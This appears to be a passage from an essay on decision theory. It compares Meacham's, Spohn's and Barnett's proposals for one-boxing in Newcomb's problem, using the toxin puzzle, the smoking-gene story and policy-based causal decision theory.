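Here c ranges over the possible initial credence functions, P(c) is the agent's present probability that c is the right one, and c(o : π) is the probability that c assigns to the outcome o under the strategy π. Meacham deliberately leaves the colon ambiguous so that evidential and causal decision theorists can each interpret it their own way.

On the evidential reading, the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, even if the boxes are transparent, because it ranks strategies as if it had seen nothing. On the causal reading, it takes one box if adopting the strategy counts as a cause of the prediction. Barnett, following Greene, objects that using initial credences is the wrong way to get this result, because an agent facing the ordinary opaque box has seen nothing relevant that it could set aside. The verdict changes because the agent considers the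 choice from a time before the prediction, which it can do while keeping all its present beliefs.

Meacham designed the theory so that its followers act as they would have bound themselves to act. If such an agent knows its initial credences, its ranking of strategies never changes, so, like an idealised UDT agent, it has no reason to replace its rule in fair problems. It also shares the UDT agent's risk of being stuck with a bad prior. Philosophers disagree about whether there is one correct set of beliefs to have without evidence or whether people may start from different ones.

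### Spohn's causal route to one-boxing

Wolfgang Spohn was a committed two-boxer from 1976 until he came to find the two-boxers' complaint that irrationality is rewarded "self-pitying". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he claims that causal decision theorists should take one box. He adds the agent's decision to the causal graph as a node separate from the act. Usually, some earlier fact about the agent is taken to influence both the decision and the prediction. Spohn instead has the decision itself cause both the act and the prediction, so deciding to one-box makes it likely that the million is there.

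He explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, so a CDT agent that knows this can't form the intention. If the illness is as bad as losing $500, the agent would gain $9,500 by binding itself to drink. Spohn says you should decide before midnight to drink, and that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. This decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and CDT recommends it because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness.

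Spohn doesn't treat every correlation this way. In the gene story, he recommends smoking, as other causal decision theorists do. He would advise against it only if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, because a rational person would then avoid having that desire.

This account fits Newcomb's problem less well, since the agent seems to start deliberating only when in front of the boxes. Spohn suggests that a rational agent was committed to one-boxing all along and discovers this by deliberating. He thinks people can have commitments they have never thought about, just as they can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account.

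An agent like this has no reason to replace its rule before a predictor examines it, since it is already disposed to one-box. But this result depends on the agent refusing to reconsider. If it applied CDT again at noon, it would not drink the toxin. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept Spohn's graph and still say that Spohn has described a good decision to make before midnight, followed by an act that CDT doesn't recommend at noon.

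### Policy-based causal decision theory

Barnett makes a similar proposal in simpler terms. The causal graph has a node for the agent's policy with an arrow to its act, and the agent intervenes on the policy:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(POLICY = "take a in this problem")) · U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o. Like updateless CDT, the theory requires no account of logical counterfactuals. Its followers take one box in Newcomb's problem because the policy influences the prediction, and they smoke in the gene story because the policy has no effect on the gene.

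Unlike updateless CDT, the theory allows policies as narrow as a single decision. Barnett uses such a policy in the gym case. The agent is unsure whether it filled in the form, so it treats that as a fact outside its present policy and joins only if p is at least one half, as a CDT agent does. Barnett believes the theory is equivalent to Spohn's, except perhaps when the agent has already observed something relevant, in which case Spohn's verdict is unclear.

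A policy-based agent would keep its rule in Joyce's version of the problem, because it refuses the $1,000 on Monday whether or not it did anything on Thursday. How far its stability extends depends on two choices in the model. First, the agent has to ignore some of what it observes. Otherwise it would want on Thursday to bind itself to taking one transparent box, and then take both. Second, the modeler has to decide whether the policy comes before the prediction. Barnett places it before, saying that choosing to one-box also means choosing "to have been" the kind of agent that one-boxes. A causal decision theorist will ask how a choice made on Monday can settle a fact about the agent that was already in place on Friday. If it can't, the intervention has to start on Monday, and the agent takes the $1,000.
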